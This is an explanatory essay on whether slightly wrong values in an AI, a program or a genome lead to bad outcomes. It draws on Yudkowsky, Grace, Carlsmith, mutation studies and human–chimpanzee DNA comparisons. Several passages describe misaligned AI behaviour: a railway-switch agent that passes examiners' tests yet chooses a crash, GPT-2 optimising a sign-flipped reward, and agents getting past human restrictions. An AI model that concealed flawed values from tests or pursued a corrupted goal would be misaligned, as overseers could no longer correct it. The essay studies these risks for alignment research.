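# Whether values that resemble human values on paper or in the genome lead to similar behaviour

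## The claim that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future

Value fragility is the claim that if a powerful agent pursues slightly wrong values, the future it creates will be worth little or nothing by the standard of the right values. Writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial agents pursue what people want, use the claim to explain why an approximate copy of human values might not be good enough. The claim raises a question about any agent whose values come from a finite description, such as a text, a computer program or a genome. If two such descriptions are nearly the same, will the resulting agents act in nearly the same way, and will the results be nearly as good?

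In ordinary experience, similar instructions don't always produce similar results. Changing "a teaspoon of salt" to "a cup of salt" in a cake recipe alters one word but makes the cake inedible. Very different instructions can also produce the same result, as when a recipe is translated from English into French and almost every word changes.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, gave the claim its name and its best-known statement in *Value is Fragile* (2009), now on the website Read the Sequences. He wrote that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals.) He would be happy with a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share, and he thought the future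 would look like that if the inheritance succeeded. If it failed, he expected "with very high probability" something dull and pointless.

To support this claim, Yudkowsky imagined three minds, each with nearly all of human value but one piece missing. The first lacks boredom, the human dislike of repetition, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. The second knows which feelings people enjoy most but does not care whether they match reality. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third cares about real discoveries and friendships but gives no weight to experience, so it goes on making discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether this last case is possible, since consciousness still confused him.

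He also limited the claim, writing, "Not every single blow will shatter all value", though he thought more than one possible blow would do so on its own. People who repeat the claim tend to leave out this limit.

One objection is that a very intelligent agent would get bored, since boredom must have been useful or it would not have evolved. Yudkowsky replied that exploration is the useful part, and that an efficient agent needs only so much of it. Someone who moves to a new town has good reason to try a dozen restaurants and then go to the best one for the next forty years. That reasoning doesn't require valuing novelty for its own sake, which he regarded as a peculiarity of how evolution built humans. He also rejected the hope that the agent would notice its mistake. An agent that wants only paperclips picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips, and it would need the values it lacks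 to see that as an error.

Yudkowsky said that the essay delivers a conclusion, and that the defence of it takes up three quarters of what he had written on the blog Overcoming Bias. The essay also combines two cases that should be treated separately. The paperclip agent has values nothing like ours, while the mind without boredom has values very like ours, with one omission. Even if the paperclip agent would produce a worthless world, which is easy to believe, that doesn't support the much more surprising claim that near-copies would too. The argument for that claim rests on the three imagined minds.

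### Two doubts about the examples

In 2019 Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, explained why they had not convinced her.

Grace's first complaint was that each example deletes a whole component of value, as when somebody sets out to describe a good future and forgets to mention consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting that faces have nostrils. A machine-learning system, which works from many examples instead of a written definition, also produces imperfect faces, but they have nostrils, and most of the time she would accept them as very facelike. Values that a system learned this way might be somewhat off without lacking anything so basic. She thought even a handwritten description could come fairly close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it, whereas in the usual stories one writer spends an hour.

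I think she is right about the examples, or at least right that shifting a value and losing one are different errors that need different arguments.

However, the comparison with faces is weak in one respect, because it concerns faces that a model draws in the ordinary way. When engineers instead search for the image that makes a recognition network respond most strongly, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns. An agent's search through all possible futures for the one that ranks highest under its learned values looks more like the engineers' search than like drawing a face.

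Grace also doubted the argument's assumption about the agent's position in the world. Each of Yudkowsky's minds controls the entire future and keeps its values permanently, so nobody is left to notice the endless repetition and stop it. If an AI system instead has a large but partial influence on the world, and people can still retrain or replace it, its faulty values may do limited harm, depending on how fast people correct errors and how fast its influence grows. She did not claim that people will correct errors fast enough, only that this is an empirical question that the fragility argument does not settle.

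### From description to outcome

Grace's doubts concern different steps between a description of values and the resulting world. A household errand involves all of these steps.

A father leaves his daughter a note: "Get something nice for dinner, nothing too expensive." The note is a value specification, a finite description from which an agent's values come. The daughter is the interpreter, meaning whatever turns a specification into working values. A computer does this for a program, bodily development does it for a genome, and a training process does it for a set of training examples. After reading the note, the daughter has a value function, a rule that gives each possible result a number: lasagne 8, frozen pizza 6, and lobster 1 because of the price. Her choice is what she puts in the basket, which depends on her value function and on what the shop has in stock. The outcome is the dinner,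 which also depends on whether the oven works.

A small change can grow or shrink at every step. If the word "nothing" is removed from the note, a very literal reader will come home with lobster, but a daughter who knows the family's finances will guess that a word is missing and buy lasagne. If the shop has no lobster, even the literal reader may buy the same dinner as before. Identical strings can also yield opposite results when the interpreters differ. For example, "gift" means a present to an English reader and poison to a German one.

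In symbols, the interpreter I takes a specification s to a value function g = I(s), and the agent brings about x_g, the available state with the highest value according to g. Let f be the original value function and x_f the best available state according to f. The loss is then

f(x_f) − f(x_g)

or regret, as people in the field call it. It measures how much worse things turn out, by the original values, than they could have.

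Anyone testing the fragility claim has to choose where to make the change. Yudkowsky removes a piece from a finished value function. Grace considers errors that arise in the interpreter, when a training process learns values imperfectly. Mutating a 1000-byte specification introduces the change a step earlier, in the text. Evidence about a change at one of these points does not necessarily apply to another, because the steps in between may absorb or magnify the change.

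### Different words, different conduct, different worth

People who call two agents' values "different" may mean that the descriptions differ, that the agents behave differently, or that one agent's results are much worse by the other's standards. The recipes showed that descriptions can differ greatly while the results are the same. Two agents can just as easily behave differently without one's results being much worse by the other's standards.

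Two friends, Anna and Ben, spend every free Sunday either at the sea or in the hills. Anna values a day at the sea at 0.80 and a day in the hills at 0.79, while Ben values the sea at 0.79 and the hills at 0.80. Choosing separately, they never make the same choice, so by a count of matching decisions they are opposites. Yet if Ben plans all the trips, Anna loses only 0.01 per trip, or 1.25 per cent of the value she could have had, which she would hardly notice.

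*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reverse case with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and the agent can send each straight on or make it turn. If both turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
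| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees exactly with people about three of the four states, but it chooses the crash whenever it can, with a regret of 0.9, the largest possible. When offered any two of the three safe settings, it picks the one a person would, so an examiner who tried only those choices would find nothing wrong.

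The number of disagreements is a poor guide to how much is lost. In the Sunday case, Anna and Ben disagree about the value of every option, but they lose almost nothing because each value differs by only 0.01. The railway agent destroys everything because its value for a single option, the crash, is off by the entire scale.

### Some changes, most changes, or the changes that happen

The railway example also shows that a single bad case proves little. "Small changes in values are disastrous" may mean three things, each requiring different evidence: that some small change is disastrous, that most are, or that the changes a real process produces are disastrous.

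It is hard to deny that some slightly wrong values are disastrous, and Cross and colleagues prove it for a simple class of worlds. They assume that there are finitely many states, that values run from 0 to 1, and that an agent passes a test if its values differ from human values on no more than a fixed share of the states. They call a value function catastrophic if, as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit, the expected human value of the result falls to the lowest level available. This must hold for every starting distribution over states and every method of optimising that meets their definition. If people regard no state as perfect and do not value all states equally, an agent with catastrophic values can pass if the test tolerates an error about even one state. To prove this, they assign the value 1 to the state that people value least and leave the other values unchanged.

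A catastrophic agent is easier to detect when people consider some states perfect. Suppose people give 9 states out of 100 the full value of 1 and distinguish at least three levels of value overall. A catastrophic agent must then be wrong about all nine of those states and at least one more, so a test that tolerates fewer than ten errors will exclude it. Whether an error that moves one state from worst to best counts as small depends on the choice of distance measure, which researchers dispute.

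Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic near-copies exist, but they acknowledge that they do not estimate how likely a training process is to produce one. Such an estimate would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce, which their model does not include.

A claim about most changes is similarly undefined until someone specifies which changes to count and how to weight them. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate a hypothesis of this breadth, that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme" would result in human extinction. They examine an argument that any attempt to specify human values in full will be imperfect, that an agent with a faulty goal has reason to take apart the surroundings people depend on to live, in order to use them as resources, and that a sufficiently powerful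 agent will find a way past any restrictions people impose. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They also separate it from a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimisation is needed to cause extinction, and from the prediction that this will actually happen. Their hypothesis is broader than value fragility because it covers goals of all kinds, including near-copies of human values, but it is also narrower because it concerns only extinction, and a future could be worthless with people still alive in it.

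Even a proof about most possible changes would not settle what happens in practice, because some changes are more likely to occur than others. For example, most one-character changes to a prescription for 5.0 milligrams leave either the right dose or an obvious misprint that a pharmacist would query. But people do sometimes leave out the decimal point, which multiplies the dose by ten. A disastrous change can therefore be common in practice even if it is rare among the possible changes. Disastrous changes can also be rarer in practice than among the possible changes, if the process tends to avoid them or somebody checks its results.

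Yudkowsky's three minds support the claim that some small changes in values are disastrous, and his remark about blows that do not shatter all value is consistent with it. His thesis about the future is much stronger. To infer it from these minds, one also has to show that the errors people are likely to make are more like the loss of boredom than like Anna and Ben's disagreement about Sundays.

### Fragility and reflection

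The phrase "slightly different values" is also ambiguous. If two people start with slightly different desires and convictions, long thought may bring them to agree, or it may drive them further apart. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated this question from fragility. He used "values on reflection" for the consistent set of values that an agent would endorse after some idealised process of thinking things through, and he granted that nobody has made that idea precise.

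He defined value fragility as the claim that, if two agents' values on reflection differ slightly, we should expect by default that a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values would be quite low in value according to the other's. A different claim, which he called extremely non-convergent reflection, is that we should expect two agents with slightly different psychological profiles to end up with at least somewhat different values on reflection. Either claim can be true without the other. A wide range of minds might converge on the same values, even if any slight difference that remained would be ruinous under intense optimisation. Or reflection might leave everybody with slightly different values, but the differences might be harmless.

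If both claims are true, they have consequences for people as well as machines. People differ at least slightly in their desires and convictions, so each of us should expect to find little of worth in a future that somebody else has optimised to the limit. Carlsmith called this real-world divergence. Non-convergent reflection concerns how an agent arrives at its value function, while fragility concerns what happens once the agent acts on one. Carlsmith also gave a version of fragility that leaves out reflection and compares two value systems directly, since an agent might optimise hard for values that it would have given up had it thought longer.

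Carlsmith did not think that fragility holds for every pair of values. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would get all it wants in a future shaped by an agent that wants as many as possible, though the second agent would be very disappointed in a future shaped by the first. Somebody who cares only about the absence of suffering could accept a universe of paperclips, or of rocks. And an agent that gives some weight to how things go by another's standards will tend to promote the other's values along with its own.

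Carlsmith also doubted that paperclips are a fair test, because they are so far from human values that even a mild pursuit of them produces very little that people care about. An AI system that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest, but had a slightly wrong idea of each, would be a better example of a small difference. If it pursued those values mildly, it would probably act much as people hoped. Carlsmith therefore thought that the case for fragility needs some degree of extreme optimisation, enough that pursuing the slightly different values no longer serves human ones as well. He left open how much is needed and for which differences. He thought that neither Yudkowsky's examples nor the abstract arguments that usually accompany them are enough, as they stand, to show when we should expect fragility.

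## What small edits to a written description of values do

An agent's values can go wrong in the text they come from. Asking whether a small change to that text leads to a small change in behaviour requires a way to measure the change to the text, and the simplest way is to count edits. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. "Do not wake the baby" and "Do now wake the baby" have an edit distance of 1, because replacing the t in "not" with a w turns the first into the second.

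Babysitters who followed these notes literally would do opposite things. If somebody translates "Do not wake the baby" into Japanese, the edit distance is 20, one for each letter and space of the English, yet a Japanese babysitter would behave just as an English one would with the original. Edit distance therefore rates the opposite instruction as very close to the original, and a translation with the same meaning as far from it as possible.

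A small edit can also reverse what a program does. Suppose an agent's program scores every state of the world with a value function f, and the programmer types a minus sign in front of it. The agent now looks for the state with the lowest f, so its regret is the full difference in f between the best and worst available states. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short online research proposal, gives this example and calls it "essentially a one-bit change", but adds that small changes usually have small effects. It conjectures that a non-trivial share of the approximate value descriptions an AI might end up with would lead to catastrophe under strong optimisation, and that a non-trivial share would turn out well, but it doesn't estimate either share.

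### A reversed reward at OpenAI

A sign really did flip during a training run at the AI company OpenAI. *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the project, in which researchers trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a style that people liked, such as a cheerful tone. Hired raters picked the best of four continuations at a time. The researchers used these choices to build a reward, a number that predicted how much raters would like a text, and training pushed the model towards higher rewards. A second term, the KL penalty, normally lowers the score when the model's writing drifts too far from the original GPT-2's, which keeps the text readable.

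While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. According to OpenAI, flipping only the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but with both signs flipped the model kept writing natural language and was trained towards the continuations that raters would like least. (OpenAI doesn't show the arithmetic, which would help because a reversed penalty on its own would reward drifting away from normal text.) The raters had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

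*The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, a video script by the pseudonymous Writer, attributes this to one researcher's typo and a single minus sign. OpenAI mentions no typo, and two signs changed. The incident is still good evidence that an ordinary mistake can reverse an agent's goal, and that the agent may then pursue the wrong goal competently. The reward's information about the raters' tastes was just as useful for finding the text they disliked most.

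This case is weaker evidence that such mistakes do great harm, because the model could only write text and a glance at a sample showed that something had gone wrong. OpenAI suggested letting every rater halt the training, much as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling the Andon cord.

### One word that usually makes no difference

Reversing the sign in a description of an agent's values changes almost every choice the agent makes, but other edits change none of the familiar choices. An example is replacing "total" with "average" in the specification "bring about the greatest total welfare", where welfare is a number for how well a person's life goes.

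Replacing "total" with "average" doesn't change an agent's choices if every option contains the same number of people, because dividing every total by that number leaves the options in the same order. The edit can matter only when the options contain different numbers of people.

| Option | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small population | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
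| Large population | 30 | 5 | 150 | 5 |

An agent that maximises total welfare picks the large population, while one that maximises average welfare picks the small one. The small population has a total welfare of 100 instead of 150, which is a third less. The large population has half the average welfare of the small one.

If the agents can also create a million people with a welfare of 0.01 each, the total for that option is 10,000. The total-maximiser switches to it and loses 99.9 per cent of the average welfare it could have had. The average-maximiser stays with its ten people and loses 99 per cent of the possible total. The copyist's edit is the same in all three cases, but the loss grows from nothing to a third to almost everything as the agents get more options. As with the railway agent, a test could miss the difference, in this case if it covered only choices about a fixed group of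 people.

Carlsmith gives a similar example from moral philosophy. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Their written principles differ by a phrase, and the people who hold them are alike in many ways, including their styles of thinking and the blogs they write for. But if each group could fully optimise the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

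### Mutating a 1000-byte definition

These edits are hand-picked, but Yudkowsky has made a broader claim about mutating an exact definition of value. It comes from *Complexity of value*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital. The entry supposes a 1000-byte exact specification of worthwhile happiness and predicts that, under mutation, "the value created by the corresponding AI with the mutated definition falls off rapidly". LessWrong's copy lists Yudkowsky as the entry's last editor, on 14 April 2016. Carlsmith quoted the prediction in 2024 as a sign that Yudkowsky sometimes extends the idea that value is fragile from a few special omissions to many kinds of subtle change.

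Arbital's example, however, is an AI with only 950 of the 1000 bytes. It may create 0 per cent of the value instead of 95 per cent, because the missing part required a conscious observer to experience the good life. Yudkowsky's third mind had the same omission. Neither is a random mutation, which could land anywhere in the string. There are about half a million ways to insert, delete or replace one byte in a 1000-byte string, and finding out how fast value falls off would require knowing what a typical edit does.

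The effect of a small edit depends largely on how compressed the description is. For example, a household that eats one of four dinners could order from the cook with two bits: 00 for lasagne, 01 for pizza, 10 for soup and 11 for curry. No shorter fixed-length code can distinguish four dinners, and flipping either bit changes the dinner. If flipping a bit never changed the dinner, the household could leave that bit out. A fully compressed description has no spare bits for the same reason.

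If the household instead writes each bit three times, pizza becomes 000111. The cook takes the majority bit in each group of three, so 010111 still means pizza. Any single flipped bit leaves the meaning unchanged, but the message is three times as long. Ordinary English also has a lot of redundancy, so anyone who knows the language can still understand "bring abuot the greatst total welfre".

Arbital argues that human values have no very short description because there are far fewer short strings than long ones, so most 1000-byte strings can't be represented by a shorter one. It says that fewer than 1 in 1024 could be shortened to 990 bytes. That bound is true but far too loose, since 1 in 1024 is roughly the figure for saving 10 bits. Saving 10 bytes, or 80 bits, is possible for fewer than one string in 10²³. But the count applies to strings chosen at random, and human values weren't chosen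 that way. Arbital concedes that there is no general proof that human values can't be reduced to a simple principle.

If the definition has no spare bits, every edit changes the values, but not necessarily by much. Suppose that one byte records how much weight to give friendship, on a scale from 0 to 255. Flipping the byte's leading bit moves the weight by 128, and flipping its last bit moves it by 1. Four of the eight possible flips move it by 8 or less, about 3 per cent of the scale. If much of the 1000 bytes consists of weights like this, many mutations will leave the values close to where they were. But in many compressed computer files, the meaning of each part depends on the parts before it, so one flipped bit can garble everything after it. A definition garbled that badly would probably not give an agent any workable goal. Value could therefore fall slowly or quickly as mutations accumulate,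 depending on how the definition is encoded, which the claim does not specify.

The entry's practical advice is easier to accept. If one subtle mistake might be catastrophic, the designers need a way to recover from mistakes, and an intelligent agent must be willing to let them correct it.

### The wrong telephone number

*Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, argues that getting a goal system 90 per cent right does not bring 90 per cent of the value. In a comparison that people often repeat in this debate, it adds that dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number correctly does not reach somebody 90 per cent similar to him.

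A caller can get exactly one digit of a ten-digit phone number wrong in 90 ways, and all of them reach a stranger or nobody. Telephone companies assign numbers without regard to what subscribers are like, so neighbouring numbers belong to unrelated people. By contrast, a visitor who goes to house 41 instead of 42 ends up next door, where somebody can point out the right house. Setting a thermostat to 21.6 degrees instead of 21.5 makes no noticeable difference, though 91.5 would. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others so that any single wrong digit makes the number invalid, and the shop's machine rejects it.

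The comparison with telephone numbers shows that getting 90 per cent of a description right need not bring 90 per cent of the result. It gives no reason to think that descriptions of value are more like telephone numbers than thermostat settings, where a small error has a small effect. To support that claim, MIRI relies on a variant of Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom.

The same text later describes an important exception. Instead of listing good things, designers might tell an AI to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, an approach philosophers call indirect normativity. If two projects both did this correctly, and one had researchers who were 20 per cent nicer and kinder, MIRI thought we could still hope for results of about equal expected value. Small errors in the designers' beliefs about happiness or friendship might do little harm,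 because the AI would look at people to find the answer. But an error in the instruction to look at people could still do a great deal of harm.

### The shortest description

The telephone number, the thermostat and the card number show that the effect of an edit depends on the code. Kolmogorov complexity goes some way towards measuring a description independently of its code. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer (one that can run any program) print x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because the program "print 0 a million times" is short. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than contain the whole record. People in this debate who call human values complex usually mean that they have high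 Kolmogorov complexity.

The definition mentions a computer, and computers have different languages. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two universal computers U and V there is a number c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof is to put an emulator, a program that makes U behave like V, in front of the shortest program for x on V. The combined program prints x on U and is longer than the original by the length of the emulator, c, which is the same for every x. For a string of a billion bits, the difference is negligible. But a 1000-byte definition of happiness has only 8000 bits, and an emulator can easily be longer than that.

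More importantly, the theorem is about the length of descriptions and not about which descriptions lie close together. For any two specifications, somebody can build a language in which they differ by a single bit. Let s describe an agent that helps people, let t describe an agent that makes paperclips, and define a new language with three rules:

- The program 00 stands for s.
- The program 01 stands for t.
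- A program that begins with 1 means whatever the rest of it means in the old language.

The new language can express everything the old one could by adding one bit to each description, so its computer is still universal. The descriptions of the helpful agent and the paperclip agent now differ by only one bit. Their values differ as much as before, but the content of both descriptions has moved into the interpreter.

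A satellite navigation device can store the choice between "fastest route" and "shortest route" as one bit, because its programmers have already written out both goals in full elsewhere. Saying that two value systems differ by one bit therefore means very little until we specify the language used to describe them. A theory that treats simpler proxies as more probable also has to choose a language.

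### Information distance

In *Information Distance*, Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010) proposed a measure of similarity that depends much less on the choice of language. The information distance between x and y is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y and y into x. For example, if x and y are binary strings of equal length, a program that flips every bit where they differ turns either string into the other.

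Let K(x|y) be the length of the shortest program that prints x when it has y to work from. The information distance is then approximately

E(x, y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)}

One program that works in both directions can be almost as short as the program for the harder direction alone. Bennett and colleagues proved this up to a logarithmic term, which grows much more slowly than the distance itself. *Information Distance Revisited* (2018) later showed that, for the version of complexity they used, a fixed constant can't always replace this term, contrary to an earlier publication's claim.

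Switching to another universal computer changes the information distance between x and y by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x and y. Someone can still rig a language to make one chosen pair close, as with the paperclip agent, but no language can make every pair close. There are fewer than 2^(d+1) programs of at most d bits, so fewer than 2^(d+1) strings can lie within distance d of any given string.

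If a program can translate English into Japanese and back, its length doesn't grow with the text, so the information distance between a long book and its translation is small compared with the length of the book. Bennett and colleagues give the example of the positive and negative prints of a black-and-white photograph. The prints differ at every point, so counting the points that differ puts them as far apart as possible, yet people see the same picture in both. Their information distance is tiny because one short program, "swap black and white", turns either print into the other. *Algorithms for Estimating Information Distance with Application to Bioinformatics and Linguistics* states the general property that two objects that are similar by some computable metric are at least that similar in information distance.

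This strength is a serious defect when comparing values. The program "run the value function you were given and multiply the answer by −1" is only a line or two long. It turns f into −f and back, and its length is the same however long the description of f is. A value function and its negation therefore always have a small information distance, although an agent with one seeks exactly what an agent with the other avoids. The measure treats them like the two prints, which is correct in one sense, because −f contains all the information about human values that f does. The total and average welfare functions are also close, since a short program can convert one into the other by counting the people and dividing or multiplying.

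Two value functions can also be far apart in information distance and still lead to almost equally good choices. Suppose a value function scores a million options between 0 and 1, and a coin toss for each option decides whether its score rises or falls by one millionth. A program that turns the old scores into the new ones has to contain the results of nearly all the tosses, about a million bits, so the information distance is very large. Yet an agent that acted on the new scores would at worst choose an option two millionths below the best, judged by the old scores. A measure based only on how much information two value functions share cannot detect that these changes do far less harm than adding a minus sign.

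### Random changes to working programs

Nobody has a 1000-byte definition of human values to mutate, but software engineers have tried mutating programs. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) used 22 programs with more than 150,000 lines of code in total. Fourteen were real software projects, such as a web server and a file compressor, four came from a standard collection used in software-testing research, and four were simple sorting programs. Each program had a set of tests that it passed.

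The researchers made many copies of every program and made one random change to each copy. They deleted a piece of code, copied it to another place, or swapped it with another piece, sometimes in the source code that programmers write and sometimes in the low-level instructions produced from it. They changed only code that the tests ran, because a change anywhere else would have looked harmless. They counted variants that compiled to the same low-level code as one. They called a change neutral if the altered program still compiled and passed all its tests.

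| Programs | Tests | Neutral changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sorting programs | 10 tests that run all the code | 26.7% |
| 4 programs from the research collection | between 1,608 and 13,494 per program | 29.8% |
| 14 real software projects | from 5 to 360 per program | 43.7% |

Overall, 36.8 per cent of the changes were neutral, and the share was at least 21.2 per cent in every program. Schulte and colleagues concluded that software is much less brittle than its reputation suggests. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) reached the same conclusion with a different tool and programs in another language. Still, nearly two thirds of the random changes in the original experiment broke something the tests could detect.

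A neutral change, meaning one that passes the tests, can still alter what a program does. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 neutral variants of one sorting program by hand. All 35 still sorted correctly, but at least 29 ran differently from the original. Twelve, for example, printed different spaces between the numbers, which the tests ignored. For the same program, a deliberately poor test that checked only whether the program compiled and ran without crashing let through 84.8 per cent of changes, compared with roughly 27 per cent for tests that checked the output. So more than half of all random changes probably produced a program that ran without crashing but sorted incorrectly. In a value specification, this kind of error is more dangerous than one that causes a crash, because a system that keeps running can pursue the wrong goal.

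In another experiment, the researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, then produced 5,000 neutral variants of each without using any test that could reveal the bugs. In eight of the programs, at least one variant repaired a planted bug by chance, so programs with identical results on every available test behaved differently on a test that nobody had run yet. The average-welfare agent would pass every test on a fixed population for the same reason.

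Many small changes can also accumulate without altering tested behaviour. Schulte and colleagues started with a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions and produced versions 250 mutations away that still passed every test. They relied on checking each variant and discarding those that failed. About 26 per cent of single changes to this program were neutral, so if the effects were independent, ten unchecked changes would leave it working about once in 700,000 attempts.

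These figures don't apply directly to a compressed definition of value. Schulte and colleagues think ordinary programs contain a lot of unused redundancy, which compression removes. Pass-or-fail results also don't measure how bad a failure would be. The figures don't describe language models trained on differently worded instructions either, because a long training process comes between the wording and the behaviour.

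The interpreter also affects which errors get through. In *Comparative Language Fuzz Testing* (2012), Spinellis, Karakoidas and Louridas made small random changes to programs in ten programming languages to imitate typing slips. Languages that strictly check that each piece of data is of the right type rejected more of the damaged programs. The error rate was 8 per cent for C++ and 10 per cent for C#, which are both strict, but 36 per cent for the more permissive PHP, where Spinellis saw a greater risk that a typo would go unnoticed in working software. A permissive interpreter accepts mistakes without correcting them, unlike the daughter who guessed the missing word in her father's note.

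## What closeness in the genome says about motives and conduct

Random edits also happen in DNA, and the altered DNA helps to produce real animals with motives. A genome is an organism's complete DNA. The human genome is a string of about 3 billion bases, written with the letters A, C, G and T. If people's values come partly from this string, comparing genomes might show how similar two creatures' values are.

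### From bases to motives

A gene is typically a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into a related molecule, RNA, which it then uses to make a protein. Proteins build and run the body, and some are the receptors through which brain cells respond to hormones. About 98 per cent of human DNA does not code for proteins, according to Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* Some of this DNA consists of regulatory regions, which affect when and where cells make a protein and how much of it they make.

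Genes affect how a brain grows, the brain learns from its surroundings, and motives come out of the whole process. No gene contains an instruction such as "look after your children". Surroundings matter a great deal in honeybees, where the same female larva can become a queen or a worker depending on what the nurse bees feed her. A worker raises her sisters and may die stinging an intruder, while a queen lays eggs and tries to kill any rival queen.

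Biologists call the rule that leads from DNA to the finished organism the genotype-phenotype map. The genotype g is the organism's DNA, and the phenotype p is everything observable about it, from height to temper. If e stands for the surroundings, then

p = F(g, e)

Many changes to g don't change the output of F, the interpreter. A cell translates a gene three bases at a time, and each triplet stands either for one of 20 amino acids, the parts of a protein, or for "stop". There are 64 triplets, so some share a meaning. GGA, GGC, GGG and GGT all stand for the amino acid glycine, so changing the last letter doesn't change the protein. This gives some protection against errors, as writing every bit of the dinner order three times did for the household.

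Some mutations, or changes to a genome, are neutral, meaning they have little or no effect on an organism's fitness (roughly, how many offspring it leaves). In 2004 Rafael Sanjuán, Andrés Moya and Santiago Elena measured the effects of mutations in a virus that infects cattle by making 91 versions, each with one base changed, and letting them compete with the original. Up to 40 per cent of the randomly chosen changes killed the virus. Those that harmed it without killing it lowered its fitness by 19 per cent on average, and a few changes raised it slightly.

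Nobody can run this experiment on people, but in 2008 Adam Boyko and colleagues estimated the effects of human mutations from the genetic variation among living people. They estimated that 27 to 29 per cent of mutations that change an amino acid are neutral or nearly so. Another 30 to 42 per cent lower fitness moderately, by between 0.01 and 1 per cent, and nearly all the rest lower it by more.

Most human mutations fall outside the protein-coding 2 per cent and are milder. A child has roughly 70 single-base changes that neither parent had, and nearly all children grow up with recognisably human values. This suggests that the typical naturally occurring change to a human genome does not ruin a person's values. But a child inherits about 6 billion bases from both parents combined, so 70 changes amount to only one base in 86 million. The same proportion of a 1000-byte definition would be far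 less than one bit.

A mutation's effect on fitness also doesn't show how it affects motives. A mutation that left somebody indifferent to music could be neutral, since it need not affect how many children they have. A mutation that stops the heart from forming kills the embryo before it has any values to change.

### How far a human is from a chimpanzee

The popular claim that humans and chimpanzees share 99 per cent of their DNA began as an estimate from protein-coding sequences alone, according to *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*. In 2005 the first comparison of nearly complete genomes found 35 million single-base differences, or 1.23 per cent. The difference falls to about 1 per cent when positions that vary within a species are excluded, according to the review *What makes us human*. Researchers later used a different program,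 *MUMmer4*, to align 16 per cent more DNA and found a difference of 1.93 per cent.

These percentages apply only to DNA that has a clear counterpart in the other species. To compare two genomes, a program lines them up and leaves gaps where one has bases that the other lacks. The percentage difference depends on how one counts these gaps. *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), an article on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, gives an example 60 bases long. The two sequences differ at one base, and one of them has nine extra bases in a row. A single mutation can insert all nine, so counting mutations gives two differences, or 3.3 per cent. Counting bases gives ten differences (also the edit distance), or 16.7 per cent.

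Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, produced almost gapless genomes of six ape species, including the repetitive stretches that earlier researchers had left out. Depending on the species, between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome did not align one-to-one with another. The table compares the results for humans and chimpanzees with those for members of a single species. The figures in the last three rows come from The Panda's Thumb, based on this research.

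| Pair | What counts as a difference | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee | Single changed bases (2005) | 1.23% |
| Human and chimpanzee | Mismatches in a fuller alignment (*MUMmer4*) | 1.93% |
| Human and chimpanzee | Every base, including those in gaps | 13.3–14.9% |
| Two chimpanzees | Every base in gaps | 8.8% |
| Two gorillas | Every base in gaps | up to 13.8% |

Yoo and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to fast-evolving regions and partly to the technical difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA. The Panda's Thumb argues for the 1.2 per cent figure because the number of mutations, not their length, shows how closely two species are related. That is a good reason to use the figure for ancestry, but it doesn't measure how similarly two species behave. The larger figure doesn't measure that either, since by that count two gorillas can differ about as much as a human and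 a chimpanzee do, even though the gorillas behave much more alike.

A 1.23 per cent difference in bases can also affect far more than 1.23 per cent of genes. The 2005 comparison found that only about 29 per cent of proteins were identical in the two species, although a typical protein differed by just two amino acids. Small differences in many proteins, and in the DNA that controls when they are made, could matter a great deal or hardly at all, and a count of the differences can't show which.

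### Changing one gene

A male fruit fly courts a female by tapping her, singing with a vibrating wing and licking her. He can do this even if he has never seen another fly do it. The behaviour depends on a gene called fruitless, which is active in about 2 per cent of a fly's neurons. Both sexes have the gene, but they cut different pieces out of its RNA copy before making the protein.

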